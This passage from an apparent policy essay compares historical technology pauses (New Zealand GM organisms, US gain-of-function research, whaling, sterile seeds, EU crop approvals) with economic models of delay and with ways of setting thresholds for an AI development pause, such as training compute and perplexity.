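The pause no longer covered field tests. Under New Zealand's *Hazardous Substances and New Organisms (Genetically Modified Organisms) Amendment Act 2002*, ERMA could approve them only if the researchers removed or destroyed all heritable material afterwards. From 29 October 2001 through 29 October 2003, the Act barred ERMA from considering releases. It became law on 27 May 2002 and applied retrospectively to the first seven months of that period.

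The second pause was set to end on a fixed date, whether or not officials had done the work. They did finish the main legal part. The Parliament of New Zealand's *Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Amendment Act 2003* received assent on 20 October and took effect on 30 October, the day after the pause expired. It created the conditional release approval, which let ERMA require monitoring, limit how close a modified plant grew to other plants, or order its disposal. An approval with no stated expiry date would normally lapse after five years.

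The government spent more than NZ$7 million on studies of the effects of modified organisms, and the Ministry for the Environment's *Genetic Modification* (2003) said the results "will form the basis" for ERMA's decisions. But the pause limited the evidence officials could gather on one of the main questions, how modified and ordinary crops could coexist, because they had to study it "as far as is practicable in the absence of releases", in Hobbs's words.

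Releases returned to case-by-case review, and ERMA could approve one only if its benefits outweighed its risks. Very little changed outside the laboratory. In May 2026, Radio New Zealand's *Political parties negotiate controversial Gene Technology Bill, as progress stalls* still described an "effective 30-year ban" on outdoor use, a period that dates from the 1996 law, before either pause. A bill to relax the rules had drawn 15,000 submissions, mostly opposed, and the governing parties could not agree on amendments. The New Zealand pause ended on time, but strict review has restricted the same activity for much longer than the pause did. This example weakens the argument that case-by-case review is preferable because it lets useful projects through.

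### The American pause on virus research, 2014 to 2017

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new ability or strengthens an existing one. Most of it is uncontroversial, but some laboratories study how natural strains might evolve by making viruses more infectious or more harmful. After a series of safety lapses in federal laboratories, the U.S. Government (2014) announced on 17 October that it would pause new funding for projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible between them through the air.

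The pause applied to funding, so privately funded scientists could legally continue. Officials encouraged them and researchers who already held grants to stop, but didn't require it. Work under existing government contracts did stop. In its FAQ, the U.S. Government (2014) said that computer modelling, experiments on isolated genes and most monitoring of natural flu strains could continue. If it wasn't clear whether the pause covered an experiment, the funding agency would decide case by case.

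The pause would last until "a robust and broad deliberative process" had led to the adoption of a new federal policy. It didn't require anyone to find that the research was safe. Under the officials' plan, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, would evaluate the risks and benefits and make recommendations. The National Academies would hold public meetings, and the government would write the policy.

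In May 2015 the board issued a framework for the assessment (NSABB, 2015), and the NIH hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which completed the study. The principal investigator described the method in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016). Over eight months his team estimated the risk of accidents numerically, analyzed deliberate misuse partly numerically, and assessed the benefits. The team estimated how much the risk changed when a laboratory worked with a modified virus instead of the natural one, which is much easier than estimating the total risk of virus research.

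Gryphon presented the results in January 2016 (NSABB, 2016), and the board met on 24 May to finalise its recommendations (NSABB, 2016, meeting summary). Its final report concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies carried risks serious enough to need extra oversight. Like the scientists at Asilomar, the board found that the original category was too broad.

Officials had expected the pause to last less than a year, with six months for the deliberation and three for writing the policy, but each stage took about 19 months. The White House published guidance on 9 January 2017, and the health department adopted its own framework on 19 December. That day, the NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause. It had lasted 38 months because it continued by default while officials worked.

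The delay would have been more serious without exemptions. The head of a funding agency could exempt research in writing if it was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security. In November 2014 the NIH had provisionally identified 18 projects that the pause might cover. The final numbers are second-hand. According to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*, NIH director Francis Collins told the *New York Times* that the pause had affected 21 projects under way and that 10 of them later received exceptions. If those numbers are right, almost half of the projects met a test that sounds very demanding, and the pause had become something like a ban with case-by-case exceptions before it ended.

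A review before funding replaced the pause. An NIH programme officer checks whether a proposed study would create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen", and if so, a multidisciplinary group at the health department reviews it. The term covers pathogens that have been made more transmissible or more virulent and are likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. Because the new category is defined by the properties that could cause a pandemic, rather than by three named kinds of virus, it would also cover a dangerous experiment on some other virus. Experts quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* welcomed the framework but said it left important questions open, such as how to publish the results responsibly.

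### The renewed American pause of 2025

That settlement did not last. On 5 May 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, directing agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research". A broader oversight policy, written in 2024, was due to take effect the next day. Trump told the White House science office to revise or replace that policy within 120 days, and the suspension was to last at least until it did.

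The 2025 pause covers far more than the 2014 one, which was limited to flu and two coronaviruses. It can apply to work on any infectious agent or toxin if the research could have significant consequences for society and seeks or achieves one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent resist treatment or helping it evade immunity. As in 2014, lifting the pause depends on a policy. But Trump did not commission a new study of risks and benefits to inform the policy, and the words "at least until" allow agencies to continue the suspension afterwards.

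The science office missed its 120-day deadline, which fell on 2 September 2025. The order has no fallback for a missed deadline, so a late policy prolongs the suspension. After the experience of 2014 to 2017, the drafters had good reason to expect a delay and could have planned for one.

### Commercial whaling

The International Whaling Commission, a body of governments set up under a 1946 treaty, voted in 1982 to set all catch limits for commercial whaling at zero from the 1985/86 season. The rule is in paragraph 10(e) of the Schedule, the treaty's binding regulations. It covers every whale stock the commission manages, including stocks that might have survived some hunting. It does not cover subsistence hunting by Indigenous communities or whaling under a government's scientific permit.

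Paragraph 10(e) requires the commission to keep the ban under review and, by 1990 at the latest, to assess its effects on whale stocks and consider setting other limits. Read strictly, the text doesn't require governments to resume whaling if the results are good, though people often say the moratorium has outlasted its condition, and in spirit that is fair. Changing the Schedule also takes a three-quarters majority, so a minority of just over a quarter can keep the limit at zero.

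The scientists did not finish assessing all stocks by 1990, but they examined several and produced a method for setting catch limits, the Revised Management Procedure. It calculates a limit from estimates of a stock's size and records of past catches, and it allows no catch from a stock below 54 percent of its original size. This kind of condition for lifting a pause should suit a varied category, since the same formula can treat abundant and depleted stocks separately.

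In 1994 the commission accepted the procedure but declined to use it until members had also agreed on inspectors and observers. This requirement was reasonable, because whaling countries had falsified catch records, but it was not in the 1982 text. The talks on inspection broke down in the following decade. By then many members opposed all commercial whaling, and estimates of stock size were unlikely to change their minds.

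Some governments allowed whaling despite the moratorium. Norway had objected formally in 1982, which the treaty allows, and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland left the commission, rejoined in 2002 with a reservation and resumed in 2006. Japan continued to hunt under scientific permits. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that its Antarctic programme was not "for purposes of scientific research". Japan left the commission on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day.

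The moratorium is still in force for most members, and nothing has replaced it. Conservationists may well count that as a success, but any member that voted in 1982 for a pause followed by sustainable whaling did not get what it was promised.

### Sterile seeds

In the late 1990s, researchers patented a way to engineer crops whose seeds would not germinate, so that farmers could not replant them the next season. Critics called it "terminator" technology. The official term, genetic use restriction technologies, also covers crops in which a chemical switches a particular trait on or off.

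In May 2000, in Decision V/5, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity recommended that governments approve no field tests of genetic use restriction technologies, such as those that make a crop's seeds sterile, until scientific data could justify the tests. They also recommended that governments approve no commercial use until strictly controlled assessments had covered the effects on ecology, farmers' livelihoods, food security and health, and the conditions for safe and beneficial use had been validated. The recommendation has no end date and does not specify who should judge the data, so in practice each government does.

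The parties gave the lack of reliable data as their reason for the pause, then restricted the tests that would produce some of it. Greenhouse experiments can show whether the sterility works, but they show much less about how often pollen from such a crop would make a neighbour's seed sterile.

Supporters of the technology tried to loosen the decision in 2006. At a preparatory meeting in Granada that January, delegates forwarded a text that would have allowed case-by-case risk assessment of different types. Australia, Canada and New Zealand favoured this approach. Farmers' and Indigenous organisations campaigned against it, since they expected "case by case" to become a way of approving field tests one after another. In March, at the full conference in Curitiba, Brazil, the parties dropped the wording, reaffirmed the decision of 2000 and called for more research within its limits. (The same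 convention did use case-by-case language for gene drives in 2018.)

The parties have not completed the assessments or lifted the pause, and no company has sold sterile seeds of this kind. It is hard to know how much the decision contributed to the lack of sales. Monsanto, the largest company involved in the controversy, had already promised in October 1999 not to commercialise the seeds, and Brazil later banned the technology under national law. The pause may have lasted mainly because hardly anyone with influence pressed to end it.

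### The European halt to crop approvals

The European Union stopped approving genetically modified crops after October 1998, although it never formally adopted a moratorium and its law required case-by-case review. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would try to have new authorisations suspended until the EU had rules for labelling modified products and tracing them through the food chain. Together they had enough votes to block a decision. Companies could still apply and scientists could still assess the applications, but none received final approval.

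The five governments' condition was reasonably clear, and the EU met it. It passed regulations on labelling and tracing in 2003, which applied from April 2004. In May 2004 the European Commission approved a variety of sweet corn for import as food, which ended the halt after more than five years. The condition was about rules, so it didn't require an assessment of modified crops as a group, and nobody carried one out.

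By then the United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the WTO. A WTO agreement on food safety and plant and animal health requires governments to complete their approval procedures without "undue delay". The EU denied that any general moratorium existed. In *European Communities: Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, published in September 2006, a panel found that one had existed from June 1999 to August 2003. It also found undue delay in 24 of the 27 individual applications it examined. The EU said that its existing law was inadequate and that it had been waiting for better rules, but the panel did not accept this as a justification for the delays.

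The EU lost on narrow grounds, because its law promised applicants a decision and its governments withheld one. The panel did not decide whether modified crops are safe, or whether governments may require approval before sale. It also allowed that a general moratorium on final approvals might be justified in some circumstances, such as when new evidence affects all such products. A pause openly written into law would face different legal tests, and it might fail them too. The panel also ruled against national bans by six member states because the bans were not based on risk assessments, although the EU's own scientific advisers had already evaluated the products.

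Case-by-case review resumed, but the political disagreement continued. Approvals to grow genetically modified crops, as opposed to importing them, stayed very rare, and since 2015 EU law has let member states ban the growing of approved crops on their own territory.

### Comparing the endings

| Pause | Activity halted | Lifting condition | Risk assessment | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Two types of experiment | Hazards better evaluated, or adequate containment | Not completed | After 7 months, with containment rules and a smaller deferral |
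| New Zealand, 2000 | Applications for field tests and releases | Inquiry reports, then a short wait | Broad inquiry completed | In October 2001, followed by a second pause |
| New Zealand, 2001 | Release applications | Fixed date | Research funded, not required for lifting | On the date, with case-by-case review |
| US virus research, 2014 | New federal funding | New policy after deliberation | Completed | After 38 months, with review before funding |
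| US virus research, 2025 | Federally funded work | At least until a new policy | None commissioned | Policy missed its September 2025 deadline |
| Commercial whaling, 1982 | All commercial catches | Assessment by 1990, then possible new limits | Partly completed | Still in force; some countries resumed |
| Sterile seeds, 2000 | Field tests and commercial use | Data for tests; assessments for sale | Not completed | Still in force |
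| EU crop approvals, 1999 | Final approvals | Labelling and tracing rules | None for the category | In 2004, with case-by-case review |

None of the pauses that ended did so because the whole category had been shown to be safe. Participants at Asilomar admitted that they did not know whether it was. New Zealand's pause ended on a set date, the United States' when it adopted a new policy, and the EU's when it passed new legislation. This is decent evidence that a pause can end without complete knowledge. It is also a warning to anyone who supports a pause expecting work to resume only once it is safe.

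The pauses that ended in an orderly way had conditions that a few identifiable people could meet. The Asilomar organisers had to prepare a meeting, New Zealand's officials had to write a law before a set date, and the American advisory board had to commission a study. On the four questions for a conditional pause, all three do fairly well on who decides, and all left room for useful research. Each also had a replacement ready, or nearly ready, when it ended. By contrast, lifting the whaling moratorium requires a three-quarters majority in a large international body, and loosening the sterile-seed decision requires nearly every government in the world to agree.

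That difference suggests another explanation, which has little to do with drafting. One government or one profession may be able to end a pause more easily than a hundred governments can. The purpose of the pause matters too. Nearly all the scientists in 1975 wanted to resume, whereas many supporters of the whaling and sterile-seed pauses thought the activity was wrong in itself, so a better-written condition would probably not have changed their minds.

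Whether a pause ends or continues by default seems to matter less than one might expect. New Zealand's second pause lapsed automatically and the American pause of 2014 continued automatically, but review replaced both. The automatic continuation did lengthen the American pause by more than two years.

These cases cannot establish a rule. There are only six, or eight if the repeated pauses are counted separately, and they are well known partly because they were unusual. They also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one feature, such as a fixed date. An orderly ending doesn't show that the pause prevented harm or that lifting it was wise. The American government ended its pause carefully in 2017 and imposed a broader one less than eight years later.

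## What waiting costs and what it can teach

A pause can end in an orderly way and still have done more harm than good. While it lasts, people go without any benefits the technology would have brought, and nobody knows for certain that the pause is preventing harm. Economists have studied this kind of trade-off since the 1970s, first for roads and wild land and more recently for AI.

### The value of keeping a choice open

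Suppose a government can build a road through a forest. The road is worth 50. The forest will turn out to be worth either 10 or 80, with equal chances, so it is worth 45 on average. Going by the averages, the government should build now, for an expected gain of 5.

But suppose a survey would reveal the forest's true value within a year. The government could then build only if the forest is worth 10, for a gain of 40, and otherwise leave it standing. Its expected gain is now 20, half of 40. Waiting is better unless a year without the road costs more than 15. That 15 is the forest's "quasi-option value", the value of what the government learns by delaying a decision it can't undo.

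Arrow and Fisher introduced the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). In *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), Henry applied similar reasoning to a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He showed that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk. So, unlike the precautionary principle, the argument gives harm no special weight.

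As the OECD explains in its guidance, uncertainty and irreversibility make waiting valuable only if there is also a chance to gather new information. If nobody surveys the forest, the government will have the same averages next year, build the road then, and lose a year's use of it.

Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. That assumption fits a forest survey better than a new technology, because much of the evidence about a technology comes from using it.

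### A small model of a pause

The same reasoning gives a rough test for pausing a whole category. It needs six quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the category contains a catastrophic case.
- *L* is the loss if that case goes ahead.
- *m* is the chance that review would miss it today.
- *n* is the chance that review would miss it after a pause spent improving the assessment.
- *b* is the benefit people forgo in each year of delay.
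- *T* is the number of years of delay.

Without a pause, the expected loss is *pLm*, and after one it is *pLn*. The pause pays when the difference is larger than the benefit forgone:

*pL*(*m* − *n*) > *bT*

If *p* = 0.1, *L* = 1,000, *m* = 0.3, *n* = 0.1 and *b* = 5, the expected loss falls from 30 to 10, a gain of 20. Each year of the pause loses 5, so the pause is worthwhile if it achieves this reduction in less than four years. If the assessors achieve it in one year, the pause should end then, with a net gain of 15.

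If review is no better afterwards, *n* equals *m*, the gain is zero, and the pause doesn't pay for even a day.

In practice *n* depends on how long the pause lasts. Suppose a year of work halves the chance of a miss, and the other numbers stay the same:

| Years of pause | Chance of a miss afterwards | Expected loss avoided | Benefit forgone | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
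| 2 | 0.075 | 22.5 | 10 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 0.0375 | 26.3 | 15 | 11.3 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 28.1 | 20 | 8.1 |

A two-year pause is best here. A three-year pause would still leave society better off than no pause, but the third year avoids less than 4 of further loss and costs 5.

Long pauses make sense when learning is neither very slow nor very fast. If the chance of a miss fell by 10 percent a year, the first year of a pause would avoid a loss of 3 and wouldn't be worthwhile. If it fell by 90 percent a year, the first year would avoid a loss of 27 and the second 2.7, so the pause should end after one year.

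Rivals shorten the time. Suppose companies outside the pause account for half the danger and ignore the improved method of review. The gain drops from 20 to 10, and the pause pays for up to two years instead of four. (If customers can switch to the rivals, society also forgoes less than 5 a year, though the companies that stopped lose more.)

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two states racing to build advanced AI. Each gets safer results by spending longer on research, with diminishing returns. The paper describes contenders who justified going faster by believing they were better at safety than the others. If both sides believe that, neither has much reason to wait.

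The model is most useful for finding the source of a disagreement. If two people agree on everything except *p*, the one who puts it at 0.1 would accept a pause of four years, while the one who puts it at 0.01 would accept less than five months. For a new technology, nobody can measure *p* well enough to say which of them is right.

### Losses without a price

Setting *L* at 1,000 assumes that people can express the loss in the same units as a year's benefits. Nobody has a convincing way to do that for the extinction of a species, let alone of humanity. Treating the loss as infinite doesn't help, because then the slightest improvement in review would justify a pause of any length.

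*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models AI and extinction, reports that its results depend heavily on how averse people are to risk. Even on its more conservative assumptions, it concludes that society invests far too little in AI safety research. That finding supports funding the research, but it doesn't establish how long to halt development.

Without a value for the catastrophe, the test can still be used to work out how large the loss would have to be to justify a pause. With the original numbers, a two-year pause gives up 10 in benefits, and better review lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.02. The pause is therefore worthwhile if the loss would be greater than 500, or 100 years of the forgone benefit. People who can't put a value on a catastrophe may still be able to say whether it would be worse than that.

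### Adopting a technology gradually

Some sectors can adopt a new technology while others wait. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some sectors that adopted it won't be able to switch back, and the damage will be greater the more capable the technology has become.

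In this model, society learns just from time passing without a disaster. Suppose people start out believing there is a 10 percent chance that a disaster is coming, and that it would take five years on average to arrive. After ten years without a disaster, they should put that chance at about 1.5 percent.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption should be gradual. When sectors differ only in potential damage, the least dangerous should adopt first, and adoption usually starts slowly and accelerates once people are fairly sure there will be no disaster. If the potential damage is large, a technology that improves faster should eventually spread more slowly, because its damage also grows faster and a short delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. Private firms adopt too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. Sector-specific taxes could correct this. If regulators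 can't set these, they could ban the technology in the sectors with the most potential for harm until the risk is low enough, which amounts to a pause on a narrower category.

These results support slowing down more clearly than stopping everything. They also rest on the convenient assumption that society learns equally fast however many sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this on the grounds that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. That is plausible for disinformation, but less so for harms that appear only when millions of people use a system together. The model also assumes that people are risk-neutral and that extra output can make up for any damage, which is hard to accept if the damage could be extinction. Acemoglu and Lensman call their work a first attempt and advise caution in interpreting it.

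In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) drop the assumption about learning. In their model, people learn both by using a technology more and by waiting, and nobody can scale it back down. The company may know more than the regulator and doesn't bear all the harm. They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result from an "adaptive speed limit". This limit caps how far the technology may scale up in each period, and the regulator revises it as evidence comes in.

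A pause is then a period in which the cap doesn't rise. The proof supports adjusting the cap as evidence comes in, rather than fixing the whole schedule in advance. It doesn't show when the cap should stop rising, because that depends on how dangerous the technology looks and how much we can learn by waiting.

### People who die while waiting

In the small model, a forgone benefit is just a number, but some people who miss a benefit will never get it later. If the technology is a cure, the delay, too, is irreversible for patients who die during the pause.

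*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) bases its argument on the deaths that occur while we wait, about 170,000 a day or 62 million a year. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and raise average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 1,400, and that a launch that goes wrong would kill everyone. He counts only the interests of people alive today.

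On those assumptions, launching immediately gives people a longer expected life than never launching, unless the chance of killing everyone is above about 97 percent. A 3 percent chance of living 1,400 years averages 42 years, which is more than the 40 people would expect without a launch. The threshold depends heavily on how many years superintelligence would add. If it added only 20, the threshold would be about 33 percent.

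Bostrom then allows for waiting while safety research reduces the risk. People should keep waiting as long as another year's fall in risk saves more expected life than ordinary deaths take away. Starting from a 50 percent risk, his basic formula gives these results:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | None | 50 percent |
| 10 percent | 9.4 years | 19 percent |
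| 50 percent | 3.9 years | 3 percent |
| 90 percent | 1.7 years | 1 percent |

As in the small model, moderate progress justifies the longest delay. A launch can be "optimal" by this standard even if it has a 19 percent chance of killing everyone.

Later versions of the model give less weight to distant years, assume life after superintelligence is better as well as longer, and account for people's caution about gambling with their lives. These changes affect the delays, but most stay modest. In the version most relevant to a pause, safety research speeds up once researchers can study the actual system, then slows again as they run out of tractable problems. The best plan in that version is often to develop the system quickly and pause for months or a few years just before full deployment.

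Bostrom also adds safety tests, which a dangerous system is more likely to fail. The best plan then has no fixed launch date. Developers launch early if the tests go well and keep working if they don't. This supports tying the end of a pause to evidence, provided the people in charge act on the results.

The main objection is that the calculation leaves too much out. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader called it technically correct but of almost no relevance to policy, and expected people to quote it as a general case for acceleration. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads it that way and calls the position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. His reading has some support, because in several scenarios the paper recommends developing AI faster than it would otherwise arrive. But Bostrom also recommends a pause near the end of development and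 says the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy.

The decision to count only living people matters more than any of the technical choices. If future generations count, the loss from extinction is far greater than eight billion lives, and most future people lose nothing from a delay of a few decades. Bostrom acknowledges this and notes that he showed in 2003 that even very long delays could be best from that point of view if they made extinction less likely.

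Binder's earlier *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs the danger of launching AGI against other dangers to humanity that build up during a delay. Binder was surprised at how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more risk. People who agree on every fact about AI could therefore still disagree about a pause because they differ on whose lives to count.

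### Catch-up after a pause

Development may speed up when a pause ends. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, developers can suddenly build much more powerful systems, and people will have had no practice with the ones in between. Bostrom lists this "overhang" among the ways a pause could backfire. In the small model, a rush of new systems might raise the reviewers' chance of a miss from 0.1 to 0.2. That would halve the gain to 10 and cut the longest worthwhile pause to two years.

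Catch-up also has an advantage, because if developers make up lost ground quickly, a one-year pause delays the benefits by less than a year.

Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* estimates how a burst could change the danger. Gan separates the danger of operating an AI system, which grows with every month of use, from the danger of each step to a stronger one. A pause stops the steps to stronger systems, but people remain exposed to the systems they already have. Gan applies this model to an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually all mental work. Gan takes the chance of catastrophe at full speed, 75 percent, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent, though the researchers were answering different questions.

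If the developer pauses for 12 months at the start and learns nothing, the chance of catastrophe still falls by almost 5 percentage points. The developer's computing power quadruples during the pause, so it then moves through the later stages faster and spends fewer months operating the most dangerous systems. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the chance of catastrophe, because people are left with a system that is already dangerous.

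This is an exception to the rule that a pause without learning is never worthwhile, but it depends on Gan's assumption that a step is equally dangerous however fast the developer takes it. People who worry that developers will rush to catch up after a pause think hurried steps are more dangerous. If they are right, even the early pause could add risk.

A regulator could limit the burst by keeping some restrictions after the pause. With four times the computing power, Gan's developer could match its original pace using one-eighth of its computers for development instead of half, and put the rest into safety research. A year of safety research followed by this slower restart leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, even if the research is only 69 percent as productive as the scenario assumes. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services and get nothing for the first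 30 months.

If the research is as productive as assumed, a cheaper plan leaves the same 8 percent risk and costs customers about 4 percent. But nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* presents these figures as consequences of its assumptions, not as estimates.

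## Which AI systems a pause would cover

Gan's calculations follow one developer through a known series of systems, so Gan never had to decide which systems a pause would cover. Anyone drafting a real pause has to decide, and "frontier AI" is a poor place to start. Like "flame retardant", the term doesn't specify how the things it covers could hurt anyone; it only ranks models. A criminal might use a frontier model to break into a hospital's computers, or a company might lose control of one that runs its experiments.

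There is a better case for pausing a narrower category, the models more capable than any that people have tested. Nobody knows what any of these models will be able to do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), acknowledged this in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, when he published scores for the company's models. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he stressed that it had not been obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which scores. He expects more abilities to appear soon, and said OpenAI may not be testing for them.

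The possibility of unforeseen abilities is a weaker basis for a category than a shared mechanism. Biologists can explain how a mirror bacterium might get past an immune system, but nobody can explain how an AI ability that hasn't appeared yet might cause harm. That possibility is still a reason to treat untested models as a group and to draw the line just beyond the models people already know.

### "More powerful than GPT-4"

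The best-known call for a pause came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of new technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4", which OpenAI had released that month. The signatories wanted to stop a race towards "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities", not AI in general. As far as the public knew, no system more powerful than GPT-4 existed yet, so nobody would have had to give up a tool they were using.

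The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" called for a pause on training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" but did not define "powerful". A laboratory could have compared its next model with GPT-4 by training compute, exam results or coding ability, and chosen whichever measure put its model below GPT-4. OpenAI's rivals could not have used training compute, because OpenAI had not published the figure for GPT-4.

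A threshold tied to one model also goes out of date. In 2026, a pause on models more powerful than GPT-4 would cover many ordinary commercial models. Drafters could replace "GPT-4" with "the best model on the market", but a company could then raise the threshold by releasing a stronger model, and the pause would give it a reason to do so.

### 10^25 operations

Training compute is popular with lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training a model. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, then by six. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

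Lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have used the same number, 10^25, with very different consequences. Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, an advanced AI system is generally one that took at least 10^25 operations to train, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that was still unreleased. (Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts a finished model to a particular job.)

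The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can still train and sell the model, and can argue that it doesn't pose the risks the law covers. The Commission can also apply these rules to models below the threshold.

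If the threshold covers a harmless model, the European developer does some unnecessary work, while the American developer has to stop. A rough threshold is therefore much easier to defend in the European law.

The bill's threshold is also low for a pause. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the threshold would cover models from as early as 2023. By mid-2025, Epoch had counted more than 30 models above 10^25. As The Standard describes the pause, people could keep using models already released. But a hospital that wanted to fine-tune the large Llama model to summarise discharge letters would have to wait until the pause ended.

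The same threshold excludes some stronger models. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the bill's threshold. DeepSeek reported that V3 beat the large Llama model on most of its tests.

### Getting more from the same compute

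Models like V3 are possible partly because developers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer operations. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Epoch researchers and colleagues, estimates that the compute needed for a given level of text prediction had halved about every 8 months (range 5 to 14), an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year (range 1.8 to 5.3). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which compares models across many tests of ability, gives higher estimates. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes much of the gain to methods that help large models far more than small ones, so a single rate may not fit every model.

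The uncertainty matters a great deal after only two years:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Past compute that 10^25 operations would match after two years | Compute then needed to match 10^25 operations today |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3.2 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^24 |
| 3 times | 9 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 6 times | 3.6 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^23 |

If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of 3 each year, it halves in less than eight months, which is enough to bring a new model as good as GPT-4 down to the bill's threshold. If it falls by a factor of 6 each year, two years of progress would let a developer match today's 10^25 FLOP run with less compute than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, by Epoch's estimate. Finke therefore thinks a cap on training compute would not pause AI, even if it were lower than what developers commonly use, because better methods and data would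 keep improving models that stay under it.

The bill partly addresses this by having the head of a new federal department adjust the threshold every year. To keep the threshold at the same level of capability for two years, that official would have to divide it by 9 if the middle row is right, or by 36 if the bottom row is. Each cut would also bring more small companies and universities under the pause. If the official raised the threshold instead, the pause would no longer cover any system that fell below it, even though the main condition for ending the pause had not been met.

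Another Senate bill, S. 2938, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, according to Congress Docket, unless the Secretary of Energy writes a different definition and Congress approves it. That threshold would exclude GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. But progress of 3 times a year would close the tenfold gap between the bills in only about two years, and 6 times a year would close it in about 15 months.

### Perplexity

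Regulators could avoid this problem by measuring what training achieved instead of how much computing went into it. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed basing shared thresholds on perplexity alongside other evaluations, and called perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ".

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Testers take text that the developer kept out of training and record the probability the model gave to each token that came next. They take the natural logarithm of each probability, reverse its sign and average the results to get the log-perplexity. Lower is better. For example, if a model gives two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4, the values are 0.69 and 1.39, and the log-perplexity is 1.04. Perplexity is *e* to the power of 1.04, or about 2.8, as if the model had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens each time.

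OpenAI scores its models on how well they predict a fixed sample of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Lower scores mean better predictions. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and a model at about 0.76 began answering long-standing open questions in mathematics. If the scores are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 47 percent for that model. Nobody could have predicted from that ten-point rise that the model would answer open questions in mathematics. A regulator could forbid training models to scores below 0.70, but would have little idea which abilities that prevented.

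Perplexity has an advantage over compute because a more efficient training method is reflected in the score. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Ajeya Cotra called perplexity a natural measure to set limits around. The other doubted that it was exactly right but thought it much better than compute alone.

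Pachocki conceded several weaknesses. The most damaging is that perplexity doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. A model that reasons step by step can solve harder problems without predicting text any better. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all the company's progress in that period came from something other than better text prediction. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score might have allowed all of that progress.

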